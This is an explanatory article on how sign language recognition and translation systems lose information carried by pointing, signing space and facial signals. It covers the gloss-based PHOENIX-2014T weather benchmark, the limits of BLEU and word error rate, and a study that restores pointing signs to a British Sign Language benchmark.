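# How sign language AI misrepresents signed languages

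## Signed languages and the systems that process them

Signed languages are natural languages that people produce with the hands, face and body and understand by eye. They arose in deaf communities, and each has its own vocabulary and grammar. Nobody knows exactly how many there are, because many have little or no documentation and linguists disagree about where a dialect ends and a separate language begins. *Sign language vitality through the lens of a pioneering interactive Atlas* (Webster and Hosemann, 2025) cites two catalogues of the world's languages, Ethnologue, which lists 159 signed languages, and Glottolog, which lists 215. The United Nations repeats a World Federation of the Deaf figure of more than 300. Given this uncertainty, "more than 200" is about as precise an estimate as is sensible.

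Sign language AI is software that labels the signs in a video, turns signing into written or spoken sentences, or produces signing from text. Deaf people strongly criticised much of the early work. In their review *Machine Translation for Sign Languages*, Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues (2027), a deaf and hearing team at the University of Surrey, write that this work showed little understanding of the languages and often trivialised the problem. A recurring complaint is that the software drops whatever doesn't fit into a row of written words.

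Signed languages are languages in their own right, not manual versions of the local spoken language. Britain and the United States share English, yet British Sign Language (BSL) and American Sign Language (ASL) are unrelated. *Lexical frequency in British Sign Language conversation* (Cormier, Fenlon and colleagues, 2011) notes that BSL is instead related to the signed languages of Australia and New Zealand. Hearing institutions were slow to accept any of them as languages. In 1880 an international congress on deaf education banned the teaching of signed languages in favour of speech therapy, and scholarly recognition began only with William Stokoe's 1960 study of ASL.

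*Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Moryossef and colleagues, 2021) covers that history and also reports an old finding that is important for software. An ASL sign takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, but the two languages convey information at a similar rate. Signers make up the time partly by expressing at once what English expresses one word after another. One hand can make the sign for "cup" while the other points at a particular cup, which means "that cup". Slowing down the movement of a verb can add "slowly" without an extra sign.

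### What the hands, face and space contribute

A manual sign is made with the hands. Linguists describe it by its handshape, location on or near the body, movement and palm orientation, and changing any one of these can change the meaning. In its dictionary form, the BSL sign for "give" moves from near the signer's chest to the space just in front. A sign like this, with a settled form and meaning, is called a lexical sign.

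Non-manual features are signals from the brows, eyes, mouth, head and torso. Some add emotion, as tone of voice does, and others are part of the grammar. In many signed languages, a headshake can negate a sentence even when the hands make no negative sign. Mouthing is also a non-manual feature. The signer silently forms a word from the surrounding spoken language, such as the English "where" during a BSL question. *Sociolinguistic Variation in Mouthings in British Sign Language* cites earlier research that found mouthing on 77% of signs in interviews, news and lectures and on 50% in stories, although the whole news sample came from one television interpreter.

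Fingerspelling uses a manual alphabet to spell out a written word letter by letter, usually a name or a new term. Cormier and colleagues give the tea brand Twinings as an example from BSL.

Signers use the area around their body, called signing space, to keep track of people and things. Someone talking about an absent sister can assign her a spot on the left, and pointing there then means "she" or "her". Pointing at their own chest means "I". The same pointing movement can mean "he", "there" or "that", depending on context, and even trained annotators cannot always tell which meaning is intended. Cormier and colleagues counted 5,697 pointing signs in BSL conversation and labelled 789 of them, about one in seven, simply as points because they could not determine their function.

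In a depicting sign, the hand stands for a thing and shows its shape, position or motion. To describe a car that swerves and crashes, in Yin and colleagues' example, a signer takes the handshape for vehicles, swerves the hand and runs it into something. No dictionary could list that movement, because the signer shapes it to fit the event. Finally, in enactment, the signer plays a character with their own body. A signer retelling a conversation between a tall person and a short one can shift to one side and look up to play the short one, then shift to the other side and look down to play the tall one. These shifts show who is speaking, so the signer doesn't need to identify the speaker with the hands.

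Researchers often quote an estimate that about 60% of the signs in spontaneous discourse are lexical, meaning that a dictionary could list them. *What's the Point?* (Ranum, Hadfield and Bowden, 2026) takes this estimate from *Using conversational data to determine lexical frequency in British Sign Language* (2014). The 2014 study used 24,823 signs from conversations in the British Sign Language (BSL) Corpus, a video collection of 249 deaf signers filmed in eight regions of the UK.

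In an earlier count of almost identical size from the same corpus, Cormier and colleagues took about 500 signs from each of 50 people. Lexical signs made up 62.0% of the total and pointing signs 22.9%. Gestures and enactment, counted together, made up 8.7%, though well over half of that was one palm-up gesture that works rather like the English "well". Fully fingerspelled words made up 2.5% and depicting signs 2.3%, and the rest were name signs and a few small categories.

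The 60% is an estimate for one language in one kind of talk. Comparable counts put lexical signs at 73.2% in ASL and 65.0% in Auslan, the Australian language, but those studies mixed conversation with interviews and stories and defined their categories differently. The share of depicting signs depends heavily on the kind of talk. In ASL they made up 1.1% of signs in casual conversation but 17.7% in narratives, and in Auslan 7.3% and 21.4%. A system that handles casual conversation might therefore fail on a story.

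By these percentages, a system with a perfect dictionary of BSL would still lack a settled meaning for roughly two signs in five. The percentages also describe only the hands, since the count has no separate row for the brows, mouth and gaze, which signers use alongside the signs.

### One sentence, channel by channel

Take the English question "Did she give him the book?" Suppose that a BSL signer has already mentioned a woman and placed her on the left, and a man and placed him on the right. The signer now makes the sign for "book", points left, and makes the sign for "give" so that it travels from left to right, with the brows raised. (Other orders are possible; sign order is fairly flexible in most signed languages.)

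A verb's movement can show who is acting on whom, as word order does in English. Fenlon, Schembri and Cormier (2018), in *Modification of indicating verbs in British Sign Language*, explain that the start of "give" can mark the giver and the end the receiver, so reversing the movement reverses the roles. The dictionary form of "give", which moves outward from the chest, can mean "I give you". Some verbs are less flexible. "Say" always starts near the signer's mouth, no matter who the subject is, and only its endpoint changes.

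| Channel | What it contributes | The sentence without it |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical signs | A book and an act of giving | "Did she … him …?", a question about two people with no event in it |
| Places in signing space | Left is the woman, right is the man | "Did someone give someone else the book?" |
| Pointing sign | Picks out the woman | Unchanged, as long as the verb starts from her place; otherwise the giver disappears |
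| Path of the verb | She gives and he receives | "Did she give the book?", with no receiver |
| Raised brows | Marks a yes/no question | "She gave him the book." |
| Mouthing of "book" | Repeats the hand sign in English | Unchanged |

Most of this happens at once. As the hand moves from left to right, the viewer takes in the act, both participants, their roles and the fact that the signer wants an answer.

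The table also shows some redundancy, which signers rely on. Fenlon and colleagues examined 1,436 verbs of this type in BSL conversation and found that signers do not have to direct them through space. When a signer leaves "give" in its dictionary form, the pointing signs and the context have to identify the people involved. A system that ignores pointing might interpret one sentence correctly but fail to identify the giver in the next.

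English also requires gendered pronouns such as "she" and "him", but pointing signs have no grammatical gender, so nothing in the six rows is marked as feminine or masculine. To choose the right pronoun, the translator has to remember whom the signer assigned to the left, which may have happened several minutes earlier.

In BSL conversation, a viewer cannot reliably tell from the brows alone whether a question is yes/no or open, although the textbook rule is that raised brows mark a yes/no question. *Manual wh-signs and English wh-mouthings differentiate BSL content and polar questions* (2025) analysed 416 yes/no questions from 40 signers in the BSL Corpus. Among those whose only brow or eye movement was one of the three most common kinds, 58% had raised brows, 26% had a downward movement and 16% had a squint. Open questions, such as those asking "who" or "where", had raised brows 35% of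 the time.

Signals from the face and head still matter because the hands rarely mark a yes/no question. In 86% of the yes/no questions, the signer made no manual question sign, while 98% had some signal from the face or head. Software that tracks only the hands would usually be unable to distinguish a yes/no question from a statement, and at least one ASL translation model does translate such questions as statements. Open questions are easier to identify because about three quarters included a manual question sign and about three quarters included a mouthed English question word.

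### Recognition, translation and generation

Sign language recognition takes video of signing and outputs labels. In isolated recognition, each clip contains one sign, and the system labels it. In continuous recognition, the system receives an unbroken stretch of signing and returns the labels in order, so the question about the book might come out as BOOK POINT GIVE. This output is useful for searching a video for a particular sign. It is not a translation, although Yin and colleagues note that some earlier papers called it one.

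Translation turns the same video into a sentence, such as "Did she give him the book?" Early systems used recognition to produce a row of labels, then translated the labels into English or German as if they were a foreign text. Many newer systems skip the labels and learn to translate the signing directly. Translation can also run the other way, from a written or spoken sentence into signing.

Generation produces the signing that a viewer sees, as a cartoon-like avatar, a moving skeleton or realistic video. A common design turns the text into labels, the labels into body movements and the movements into a picture of a person. Here too, some newer systems leave out the labels. The English text lacks some of the information the system needs. "Did she give him the book?" gives neither person a position on the left or right, so the system must choose a place for each, direct the verb from one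 place to the other and keep the same places for as long as the conversation needs them.

The information a system gets depends heavily on the form in which it receives the signing. Video is the fullest form because it shows the face, hands and space together. But it takes a lot of storage and computation, and much of what it records is irrelevant, such as wallpaper and clothing. Researchers also cannot easily share it, because hiding a signer's face hides part of the language.

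Pose landmarks replace each video frame with the coordinates of points on the body, like a stick figure. This removes the background and most of what identifies the person. Yin and colleagues consider the loss of information fairly small when the coordinates are accurate, but the tracking makes errors, and how much is lost also depends heavily on which points the designers choose. Ranum and colleagues, whose system detects pointing signs, use 8 points on the upper body and 21 on each hand. That is reasonable for pointing, but the same skeleton would be a poor basis for detecting questions because it has no points that trace the eyebrows.

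Glosses are written labels, one per sign, usually a capitalised word of a spoken language. They suit software built for text, but they are slow to make. Fully annotating one minute of signing can take up to 600 minutes. In the BSL Corpus, a single gloss covers a sign and its grammatical variants, so GIVE moving left to right and GIVE moving right to left get the same label, though they can mean opposite things. Linguists can add marks for direction, and often do in published examples, but a plain sequence of glosses omits them. This omission is the main argument against training translation systems on glosses.

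### Three kinds of loss

When a system translates the signer's question as the statement "She gave him the book", the fault may lie in the data, the model or the score that led its builders to believe it worked. Each fault has a different remedy, so it helps to distinguish them.

Some information never gets into the data. Glosses without direction marks do not record who gave the book to whom, and a skeleton without eyebrows does not show that a sentence is a question. Collections of isolated signs contain no sentences, so they cannot show signers placing people in space and pointing back to them. Many of the large collections consist of interpreted television, in which signers work under time pressure from speech. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that systems may learn forms influenced by the spoken language as though they were natural signing. Better modelling cannot restore information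 missing from the recordings, but more recording can supply it, and the collections have grown. In 2021 Yin and colleagues put the largest collection of continuous signing at 1,150 hours. The largest in the Surrey review, YouTube-SL-25, has 3,207 hours across 25 languages, still orders of magnitude less than what exists for text and speech.

Models also fail to use some information that is in the recording. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues find that most leading systems do not treat facial expression, brow position, head tilt or posture as an explicit input. This is limited evidence that the systems ignore these cues, because a model that receives the full video could pick up the brows without a separate channel for them. Changing the cue and checking whether the output changes would test this. The limit on memory is clearer. Current translation models work on short stretches of signing,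 whereas a place in signing space can keep its assigned meaning for a whole conversation. If the signer put the woman on the left four minutes ago, the clip that the model receives does not include that moment, and the model has to guess between "she" and "he".

The remaining loss occurs in scoring. Researchers usually score recognition systems by word error rate, which is the number of substituted, missing and extra labels divided by the number of labels in the correct answer. If the correct answer is BOOK POINT GIVE, a system that returns those three labels has an error rate of zero, even though its output omits the direction of the giving and the fact that the signer asked a question. Test designers can also exclude whole classes of sign from the count. For example, the usual scoring of one BSL benchmark excludes most pointing signs.

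Translation systems more often get a BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that the output shares with a reference translation. If the reference is "Did she give him the book?", the output "She did give him the book" contains all six of its words, four of them in a row, but turns the question into a statement. "Did he get the book from her?" is a fair translation, but BLEU scores it lower because it shares only three words with the reference, and no more than two in a row. Such scoring errors may partly average out over thousands of sentences, but a model that consistently missed questions would lose very few points, and its builders would have little reason to notice.

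Generated signing is even harder to score, and there is no agreed measure of its quality. A common method is to run the signing through a translation model and compare the resulting text with the original sentence. If the translation model doesn't use eyebrow movements, an avatar can ask about the book with a motionless face without lowering its score.

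## Written labels in place of signs: translating German weather forecasts

The standard benchmark for sign language translation is a collection of German weather forecasts. From 2009 to 2011, researchers at RWTH Aachen University recorded the interpreted news and weather on Phoenix, a public television channel. *RWTH-PHOENIX-Weather 2014 T* (Koller, 2017) describes forecasts from 386 broadcasts, in small frames of 210 by 260 pixels that show only the interpreter. *Neural Sign Language Translation* (Camgoz, Hadfield and colleagues, 2018) introduced PHOENIX-2014T, which was built from these recordings and was the first public dataset for translating continuous signing from video. Each of its 8,257 short videos comes with a German sentence and a row of glosses by deaf specialists.

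The dataset is tiny for machine translation, with about ten and a half hours of video and nine interpreters. The glosses cover 1,066 signs, but 337 of them, nearly a third, occur only once in the training videos. Nine people also can't show much of how signing varies with age, region or personal habit.

The subject is just as narrow. Forecasts are full of numbers, places and kinds of cloud, but they don't describe people giving things to each other, and a forecaster has little reason to ask a question or act out an argument. A model could do well on PHOENIX-2014T without learning to keep track of two people in signing space.

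Müller, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, point out that the interpreters in these forecasts were hearing and worked live and at speed. They sometimes dropped information, and they sometimes followed German grammar more closely than the grammar of German Sign Language. The German sentences are the announcer's own words, not translations of the signing. If the announcer forecast heavy snow in the Alps and the interpreter signed only "snow", the "correct" translation still includes the Alps. A model then loses points for translating only what the interpreter signed, and may gain some by adding plausible details about the weather.

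### From video to glosses to German

An average training video in PHOENIX-2014T has about 117 frames, and its German sentence has about 14 words, which may not follow the order of the signs. With so few examples, it is hard to train a model to match frames to words. Glosses split this task into two easier ones, recognising the signs and then translating their labels as text.

*SignRAG* (2026) explains that early systems worked this way because glosses line up with the signs, while a spoken-language sentence often has a very different structure. The translation model receives only the glosses, so it can't use any information in the video that they leave out.

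Camgoz and colleagues scored their systems with BLEU-4, the common form of BLEU that counts matching sequences of up to four words and runs from 0 to 100. The system that went through glosses scored higher, at 18.13, than the one that went straight from video to German, at 9.58. The recognition step made roughly one error for every four labels, but this lowered the score only slightly, since the translation model reached only 19.26 with the human annotators' glosses as input.

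This is the best argument for glosses. With 7,096 training videos, a model needs all the help it can get, and the glosses roughly doubled its score. The comparison does flatter them a little. The gloss system used the strongest sign recogniser of its day, while the direct system started from a network that had learned from ordinary photographs. (The recogniser had itself learned from glosses, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to each.)

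Neither system was close to usable. For a forecast about Saturday the second of April, the gloss system produced "Saturday the seventeenth of April" and the direct system produced "Friday the twenty-sixth of March". Even with perfect glosses, the model produced "the eleventh". Camgoz and colleagues found that errors were most common in dates, places and numbers, which make up much of the information in a weather forecast.

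### What a row of glosses leaves out

As a plain row of glosses, the BSL question "Did she give him the book?" becomes BOOK POINT GIVE. The same row fits all of these sentences:

- Did she give him the book?
- She gave him the book.
- He gave her the book.
- I'll give you that book.

In the video, the signer's eyebrows, the pointing sign and the path of the verb distinguish these sentences. In the last one, the pointing sign refers to the book and the verb moves outward from the signer. The labels contain none of this, so even a better translation model can only guess at it from the surrounding text or from whatever was most common in its training data. Müller and colleagues call this an "inherent and irrecoverable information loss".

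The labels can also mislead because they are words from another language. Müller and colleagues give an example from Swiss German Sign Language, KINDER FREUEN WARUM FERIEN NÄHER-KOMMEN ("children rejoice why holidays approaching"), which means "The children are happy because the holidays are approaching." A system that interpreted WARUM ("why") literally might produce a question.

Written glosses lose information even in weather forecasts. *Modeling Intensification for Sign Language Generation* (İnan, Zhong et al., 2022) compares two clips from PHOENIX-2014T, both glossed WOLKE ("cloud"). In one, the interpreter means that there is little cloud, and the sign lasts 10 frames (0.4 seconds). In the other, the interpreter means "very cloudy". That sign lasts 17 frames, and the interpreter delays the start, repeats the movement and uses more space. In 23% of the dataset, the German has at least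 one adjective or adverb and the glosses have none, though some of those words may be missing because the interpreter left them out.

The researchers then tried to repair the glosses by marking low and high intensity, so that "very cloudy" became WOLKE-INT2. A model trained on these glosses generated signing that human judges preferred. But the annotators took the intensity from the German text of the announcer's forecast without checking the video, so the marks don't always match what the interpreter signed.

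Linguists who study signing usually annotate it in layers, rather like a musical score. ELAN, the most widely adopted tool for this according to Ni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Language Datasets at Scale*, lets them attach several parallel rows of notes to one video. A simplified version for the book question might look like this, with time running from left to right:

| Layer | First sign | Second sign | Third sign |
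|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | BOOK | POINT | GIVE |
| Place or path | | left (the woman) | left to right |
| Brows | | | raised |
| Mouth | "book" | | |

A gloss-based translation system typically gets only the top row. The PHOENIX-2014T glosses also cover some mouthing but nothing else from the face or body, and Müller and colleagues consider them simplistic compared with those of other well-known collections. Written notes can record much of what the top row omits, and linguists have made such notes for parts of several signed languages. *SignBLEU* (2024) adapts BLEU to compare the hands and the non-manual features together, but few datasets have the annotation it needs because every extra layer adds to work that is already very slow.

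### A review of fourteen papers

Müller and colleagues reviewed 14 papers from 2018 to 2022 to see whether researchers who translate with glosses tell their readers about these limits. They also checked which datasets and languages each paper used, whether it released its code and how it computed its scores.

Eight of the 14 papers had no adequate discussion of the limits. The eight include Camgoz and colleagues' 2018 paper and one whose lead author, Amit Moryossef, was also one of the reviewers. Adequacy is a matter of judgement, and 14 papers is a small sample (a later review covers 101). The other findings depend less on judgement. All 14 papers used PHOENIX-2014T, and 12 dealt only with German Sign Language and German. All 14 systems translated one sentence at a time, so none could use earlier sentences to identify whom a signer had placed on the left.

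The scores were often impossible to compare because most of the papers did not explain exactly how they had computed BLEU. Müller and colleagues scored the same machine-made glosses in two ways and got 25.61 when the scoring software first split the labels into smaller pieces, but 10.18 when it left them whole. Many papers report improvements much smaller than that difference.

The reviewers recommend that researchers discuss the limits of glosses openly, test on datasets other than PHOENIX-2014T and compute BLEU with one standard tool. Glossing conventions differ between collections, so the reviewers also want researchers to prepare each collection's glosses according to its own rules. They also recommend properly tuning any gloss system used as a baseline, since a weak baseline makes a new method look better than it is.

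Müller and colleagues question whether gloss translation is worth doing. They call higher gloss translation scores on PHOENIX-2014T scientifically "near meaningless". They note that signers generally don't read or write glosses in everyday life, so a system that turns German into glosses is no use to a deaf person. Researchers might do better to work on new collections of signing, basic linguistic tools or translation without glosses.

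### Translating without glosses

Much of the field has since taken that last route, building gloss-free systems that learn from pairs of videos and sentences, with no labels in between. One part of the system turns the video into a series of numbers, and another, now often a large language model, turns the numbers into a sentence. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues describe a common first stage of training, in which the system learns to match signing with sentences of similar meaning before it learns to write translations.

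The main attraction of gloss-free systems is that they can use much more video. BOBSL, a collection of signed BBC broadcasts, has 1,467 hours of it. Annotating it all with glosses would take about 880,000 hours of skilled work if every minute took the full 600 minutes. Nobody is going to pay for that, but the programmes already have subtitles, which a gloss-free system can learn from. Google also built its 2026 sign-to-text model without glosses.

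Gloss-free systems now score almost as high as gloss-based ones on PHOENIX-2014T. Ni and colleagues list a gloss-based system with a BLEU score of 28.42, while the gloss-free systems in *Think in Latent Thoughts* (2026) and *ViPo-MLLM* (2026) score 27.22 and 27.10. Both gloss-free scores are far above the 19.26 that Camgoz and colleagues treated as an upper bound in 2018.

Higher BLEU scores don't show that the new systems have learned to use the brows and signing space. Today's language models write far better German than those of 2018, and BLEU rewards that whether or not the model has interpreted the signing correctly. Mercanoglu Sincan, Low and colleagues (2026), in *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation*, rebuilt a number of gloss-free systems in a single codebase because it was often unclear whether the reported gains came from new methods or from other differences, such as how the score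 was calculated. Glosses may also still help more than BLEU suggests, since Ranum, Fish and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BLEU*, found a gloss-supervised model 9.3 points ahead on a test of content. Success with weather forecasts doesn't carry over easily to other subjects. On How2Sign, a dataset of ASL instructional videos with a vocabulary of about 16,000 English words, the system in *Think in Latent Thoughts* scores 13.39.

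Gloss-free systems also cope badly with people they have not seen before. The usual division of PHOENIX-2014T puts the same nine interpreters in both the training and the test videos. Artiaga, Kamila and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sign Language Translation*, trained three gloss-free models in nine rounds, each time testing them on an interpreter who did not appear in the training videos. The average BLEU-4 scores fell sharply:

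| Model | Familiar interpreters | Unfamiliar interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| GFSLT-VLP | 21.44 | 10.53 |
| GASLT | 15.74 | 10.24 |
| SignCL | 22.74 | 4.18 |

SignCL had the best score with familiar interpreters and by far the worst with unfamiliar ones. It translated one clip's forecast of a mostly clear night as rain between Rhineland-Palatinate and Brandenburg. Two of the nine rounds had more training videos than the usual division, and all three models still did worse in both, so a shortage of training data doesn't explain the drop.

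A gloss-free model can, in principle, use everything in the video. But these models seem to have learned a good deal about nine particular interpreters and the usual patterns of forecasts, and a weather dataset provides little training signal for what raised brows mean.

### One English word per clip

The assumption that a sign equals one written word has persisted beyond the gloss pipeline. *Sign Language Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Javorek, Honzík and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether vision-language models, general-purpose models that accept images or video along with text, could recognise ASL signs without special training. The test used 668 clips from WLASL300, a dataset of 300 ASL signs in which each clip shows a single sign. The prompt asked the model to act as an expert annotator and return only the exact English gloss. It gave BOOK and RUN as examples of good answers and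 ruled out descriptions of hand movements.

The best of the open models, which anyone can download, named 1.35% of the signs correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5 named 15.57% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 24.40%. A specialised classifier holds the record on this dataset at 89.97%, but its task was easier because it had been trained on these signs and only had to choose among 300 labels. When Javorek and colleagues listed the 300 labels in the prompt, Gemini's score rose to 32.28%. Given the alphabetical list, one open model answered ABOUT, the first entry, for 457 of the 668 clips. All of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

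Requiring one exact word could have caused some of the errors, so the researchers also counted synonyms as correct. Gemini's best score rose only to 25.60%, which suggests that it mostly failed to identify the sign.

A second experiment gave more favorable results. The researchers showed a model a clip with a written description of how to make a sign, and asked whether the two matched. Half of the pairs matched, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that had named fewer than 1% of the signs in the first test, judged about 68% of these pairs correctly, and Gemini judged about 80% correctly. Qwen could evidently see something of the handshapes and movements but didn't know which English word went with them, so a test that accepts only the word doesn't measure what it could see.

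Naming single signs is a reasonable test for a sign dictionary or a video search tool. Javorek and colleagues chose it as a controlled first step and acknowledge that translation is harder. But the scoring still loses the same information as the gloss pipeline. A model given a video of GIVE moving from one person's place to another's would get no credit for answering "she gives him".

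## Pointing signs in a British Sign Language benchmark

Many signs in continuous signing have no corresponding English word, and pointing signs are the most common of these. The main recognition benchmark for BSL leaves most of them out of its score. Ranum and colleagues put them back and measured how well a leading model handled them.

The videos come from BOBSL, the collection of signed BBC broadcasts. It had subtitles but no complete sign-by-sign labels, so for *A Tale of Two Languages*, Raude, Prajwal and colleagues (2024) labelled six hours of it for testing. Two native BSL users spent over a year labelling about 32,400 signs, taking about an hour for every two or three minutes of video. The same paper introduced CSLR2, the recognition model that Ranum and colleagues later tested.

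### How a point gets its meaning

A signer describing a quarrel between her sister and a neighbour might sign SISTER and point left, then sign NEIGHBOUR and point right. If she later points left and signs ANGRY, she means that her sister was angry, but if she points right, she means that the neighbour was. The labels for both sentences are POINT ANGRY.

To tell them apart, a viewer must see where the signer points and remember who is currently in each place, since the signer can give the same place to somebody else later in the story.

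CSLR2 processes one subtitle's worth of video at a time, 3.4 seconds on average. It analyzes the signing in windows of 16 frames, less than a second each, moving forward two frames at a time. The next stage adjusts each window's result using the rest of the clip, and the model then picks the closest match from about 8,000 English words. CSLR2 therefore uses some context, but the clip is too short to include the moment a minute earlier when the signer assigned her sister a location in space.

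The vocabulary is also awkwardly chosen, since it includes "he", "her", "there" and "that" but not "she", "it" or "I". Some ordinary signs also look like points. Raude and colleagues found that CSLR2 had trouble with "upstairs" and "rocket", which BSL signers both make by pointing upwards.

On interpreted television, the interpreter points at their own chest when a presenter or guest says "I", so even "me", the easiest point to recognise, can refer to several people in one programme. Ranum and colleagues note that the direction of other points may follow the layout of the original broadcast.

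### How the standard score hides the failure

The annotators gave each sign an English word where one fitted, and tagged special types such as pointing or fingerspelling. The standard score uses only the signs that have a word. Raude and colleagues acknowledge this, call the other signs outside the scope of their work, and list pointing among the things to model next. Their choice is understandable, since word error rate compares words and can't be applied to a pointing sign without one.

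Ranum and colleagues counted about 4,700 segments with the pointing tag. About 3,200 of these, roughly 10% of all the signs in the test, have no word, so the score excludes them. Another 856 have a word such as "me" or "that", and the standard score keeps some of these. The rest include signs such as "what" and "why", which use a pointing hand but don't refer to anyone.

Under the standard rules, CSLR2 had a word error rate of 69.5%. The original paper reports 65.5%, but the released version of the model does slightly worse. When the researchers restored the 3,200 pointing signs, the rate rose to just 70.5%. On pointing signs alone, the error rate was 98.4%.

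When a model already makes many mistakes, getting every restored point wrong can barely change its overall error rate. If 10 of every 100 signs are restored points, a model with an error rate of 69.5% on the other 90 gets about 63 of them wrong. Getting all 10 points wrong as well brings the total to about 73 errors in 100 signs, which raises the error rate by only about three percentage points. For a better recogniser, with an error rate of 20% on the other signs, the same failure would raise the overall rate to 28%.

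The actual rise was even smaller, probably because of how word error rate treats extra labels. If CSLR2 outputs "time" while the signer is pointing, and the answer key omits the point, "time" counts as an extra label. Once the key includes the point, "time" counts as a substitution. That is still one error, but the key is now one label longer, so the error rate goes down slightly.

To calculate the pointing rate, the researchers removed everything except pointing words from both the model's output and the correct answer, then compared what was left. They removed only the pointing words to get the rate for the remaining signs, which was 77.5%. Both rates are higher than the overall 70.5%, which is not an average of the two, because the separate calculations can count one mistake twice. If the model outputs "time" for a point, that is one error in the overall score but two in the separate scores,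 a missing point in one and an extra word in the other.

Raude and colleagues, who created the benchmark, had already calculated in an appendix that if their model perfectly recognized the words tagged as pointing, its error rate would fall from 65.5% to 56.0%. The tag also covers signs like "rocket", so not all of that improvement would come from points that refer to people, things or places.

Leaving out points would probably have a larger effect in conversation. Cormier and colleagues counted signs in BSL conversation and found that 22.9% were pointing signs, more than twice the share that the benchmark excludes.

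### Adding a detector and a memory

Ranum and colleagues then built an add-on for CSLR2, leaving the original model unchanged. One part of the add-on detects pointing signs, and another keeps track of what they refer to.

The detector receives the skeleton of a single sign, sampled at 12 moments, and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that the sign is a point. The researchers trained it on the BSL Corpus and a similar collection of German Sign Language, in which linguists had already marked the points. They penalised false alarms four times as heavily during training because each one could turn a correctly recognised sign into "me" or "there".

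At its default threshold, this conservative detector found 70% of the points in test material from the BSL Corpus but only 52% in BOBSL. Some of that drop is probably because the BSL Corpus contains deaf people's conversations, while BOBSL contains interpreted television. The detector also missed points that ran into a neighbouring sign or coincided with another sign. Its false alarms included the signs for "what", "one" and "why", although some apparent false alarms were real points that the annotators had missed.

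The memory receives the detected points in order. For each one, it measures features such as the height of the fingertip, the reach of the arm and the path of the hand. It then works through these steps:

1. It gives every person, thing or place already in memory a score for how well the new point fits. The option of starting a new entry has a fixed score of zero.
2. The highest score wins. If that is an existing entry, the memory blends the new point into the stored description, in proportions that the network has learned. Otherwise it opens a new entry.
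3. A separate check rejects a match if the new point's direction differs too much from the entry's average direction. This should stop a point at the neighbour on the right from joining the sister's entry on the left.

Training the memory required examples of points grouped by what they referred to, and few such examples exist. The researchers had a large language model group the mentions of each person or thing in English translations of the two collections, then used rules to connect those groups to the points. On three documents that they also labelled by hand, the language model's groupings were 76%, 93% and 85% accurate. The model had no access to the video, so it couldn't use the direction of a point to settle an ambiguous case.

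The detector and the memory both change CSLR2's scores for individual words. When the detector finds a point, it raises the scores of all the pointing words. The memory then further raises the score of the pointing word that CSLR2 chose most often for that entry across the whole programme. The system therefore has to process the whole programme once before it can produce its final labels, so it can't be used live in this form. The experiment also took the boundaries between signs from human annotations, which a real product wouldn't have.

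The table gives word error rates, so lower is better. The baseline for pointing differs slightly from the earlier 98.4%.

| System | All signs | Pointing signs | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSLR2 alone | 70.5% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| With detector only | 69.1% | 66.5% | 76.9% |
| With memory only | 70.1% | 89.5% | 77.4% |
| With both, preferred setting | 68.3% | 59.6% | 77.1% |
| With both, stronger boosts | 70.1% | 64.3% | 78.4% |

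The detector accounts for most of the improvement. Stronger boosts still greatly improve results on pointing signs, but they also make the system turn more of the other signs into pointing words, which removes almost all of the overall gain. The preferred setting avoids this, but it appears to have been chosen by comparing results on the test videos, so the benefit might be smaller on new programmes.

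Even in the preferred setting, cutting pointing errors by nearly 37 percentage points improves the overall rate by only 2.2 points. A team that judged its work by the overall rate would have little reason to build such an add-on. Yet the add-on is tiny compared with CSLR2, and all the reported experiments together took about 32 hours on one graphics card. CSLR2's near-total failure to detect points therefore seems to result more from what its developers trained and scored it on than from any great difficulty in the task.

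### Finding a point is not finding the person

These results show that the system outputs pointing words much more often when someone points. They don't show that it identifies the right person.

The annotations for the 3,200 restored points record that the signer pointed, but not at whom or what. Ranum and colleagues therefore accept any word from a list of about 30, including "me", "they", "here" and "those". If a signer points at her own chest and the system outputs "they", the answer counts as correct. In the story about the quarrel, either "there" or "you" would count as correct for the sister. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the pointing error rate as a lower bound on errors of meaning. Only the 856 points with a word of their own allow a stricter check.

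The evidence that the memory helps with identity, as intended, is weaker. In a test on the BSL Corpus, the memory scored 0.62 out of 1 for grouping points correctly, but the answer key came from the automatic labels. BOBSL has no answer key for identity. In the examples the researchers examined, the memory sometimes kept a "you" and a third person apart across several sentences. It also merged people whose places were close together and lost track of people who reappeared after a long gap.

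The memory chooses a word by taking a vote among CSLR2's predictions, but CSLR2 alone recovers only 6.1% of the points. If most of its guesses for the sister are wrong, the memory can choose a wrong pointing word and apply it consistently. That would count as a success in the score for the restored points.

Even a perfect grouping would show only that two pointing signs refer to the same entity. The memory doesn't attach a name to that entity, so it doesn't record that the person on the left is the sister, which a translator would need to know to write "she".

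### Depicting signs and enactment

The benchmark has a separate tag for depicting signs, which account for 2,569, or about 8%, of all its signs. This is well above the 2.3% that Cormier and colleagues found in BSL conversation, although the two projects may define the category differently. The standard score leaves out depicting signs that have no word, just as it leaves out points. Ranum and colleagues restored only the points, so the error rate for depicting signs remains unknown.

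It would also be harder to measure. A list of 30 words roughly covers most of what a point can mean in English, but Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues consider fixed gloss dictionaries insufficient for signs like these. If a signer showed a car swerving and crashing, CSLR2 would have to output the nearest of its 8,000 words, such as "car", which omits the event, or "crash", which omits the swerve. A fair test would have to measure whether the output conveys what moved, where it went and how, which word error rate can't do.

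The benchmark has no tag for enactment, in which a signer plays a character. Its nearest categories are gestures, with 876 examples, and meaningful facial expressions, with 252, but neither marks the stretches of signing where enactment occurs. Ranum and colleagues restored pointing signs to the score, but nobody could do the same for enactment because the annotations don't show where it happens.

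Enactment also changes what points mean. If the signer takes on the role of the neighbour and points at her own chest, "me" is the neighbour. Ranum and colleagues don't use gaze, which helps mark this change of role, and they warn that rotating every skeleton to face the same way may suppress torso shifts. Their system's memory could therefore assign the neighbour's "me" to the signer.

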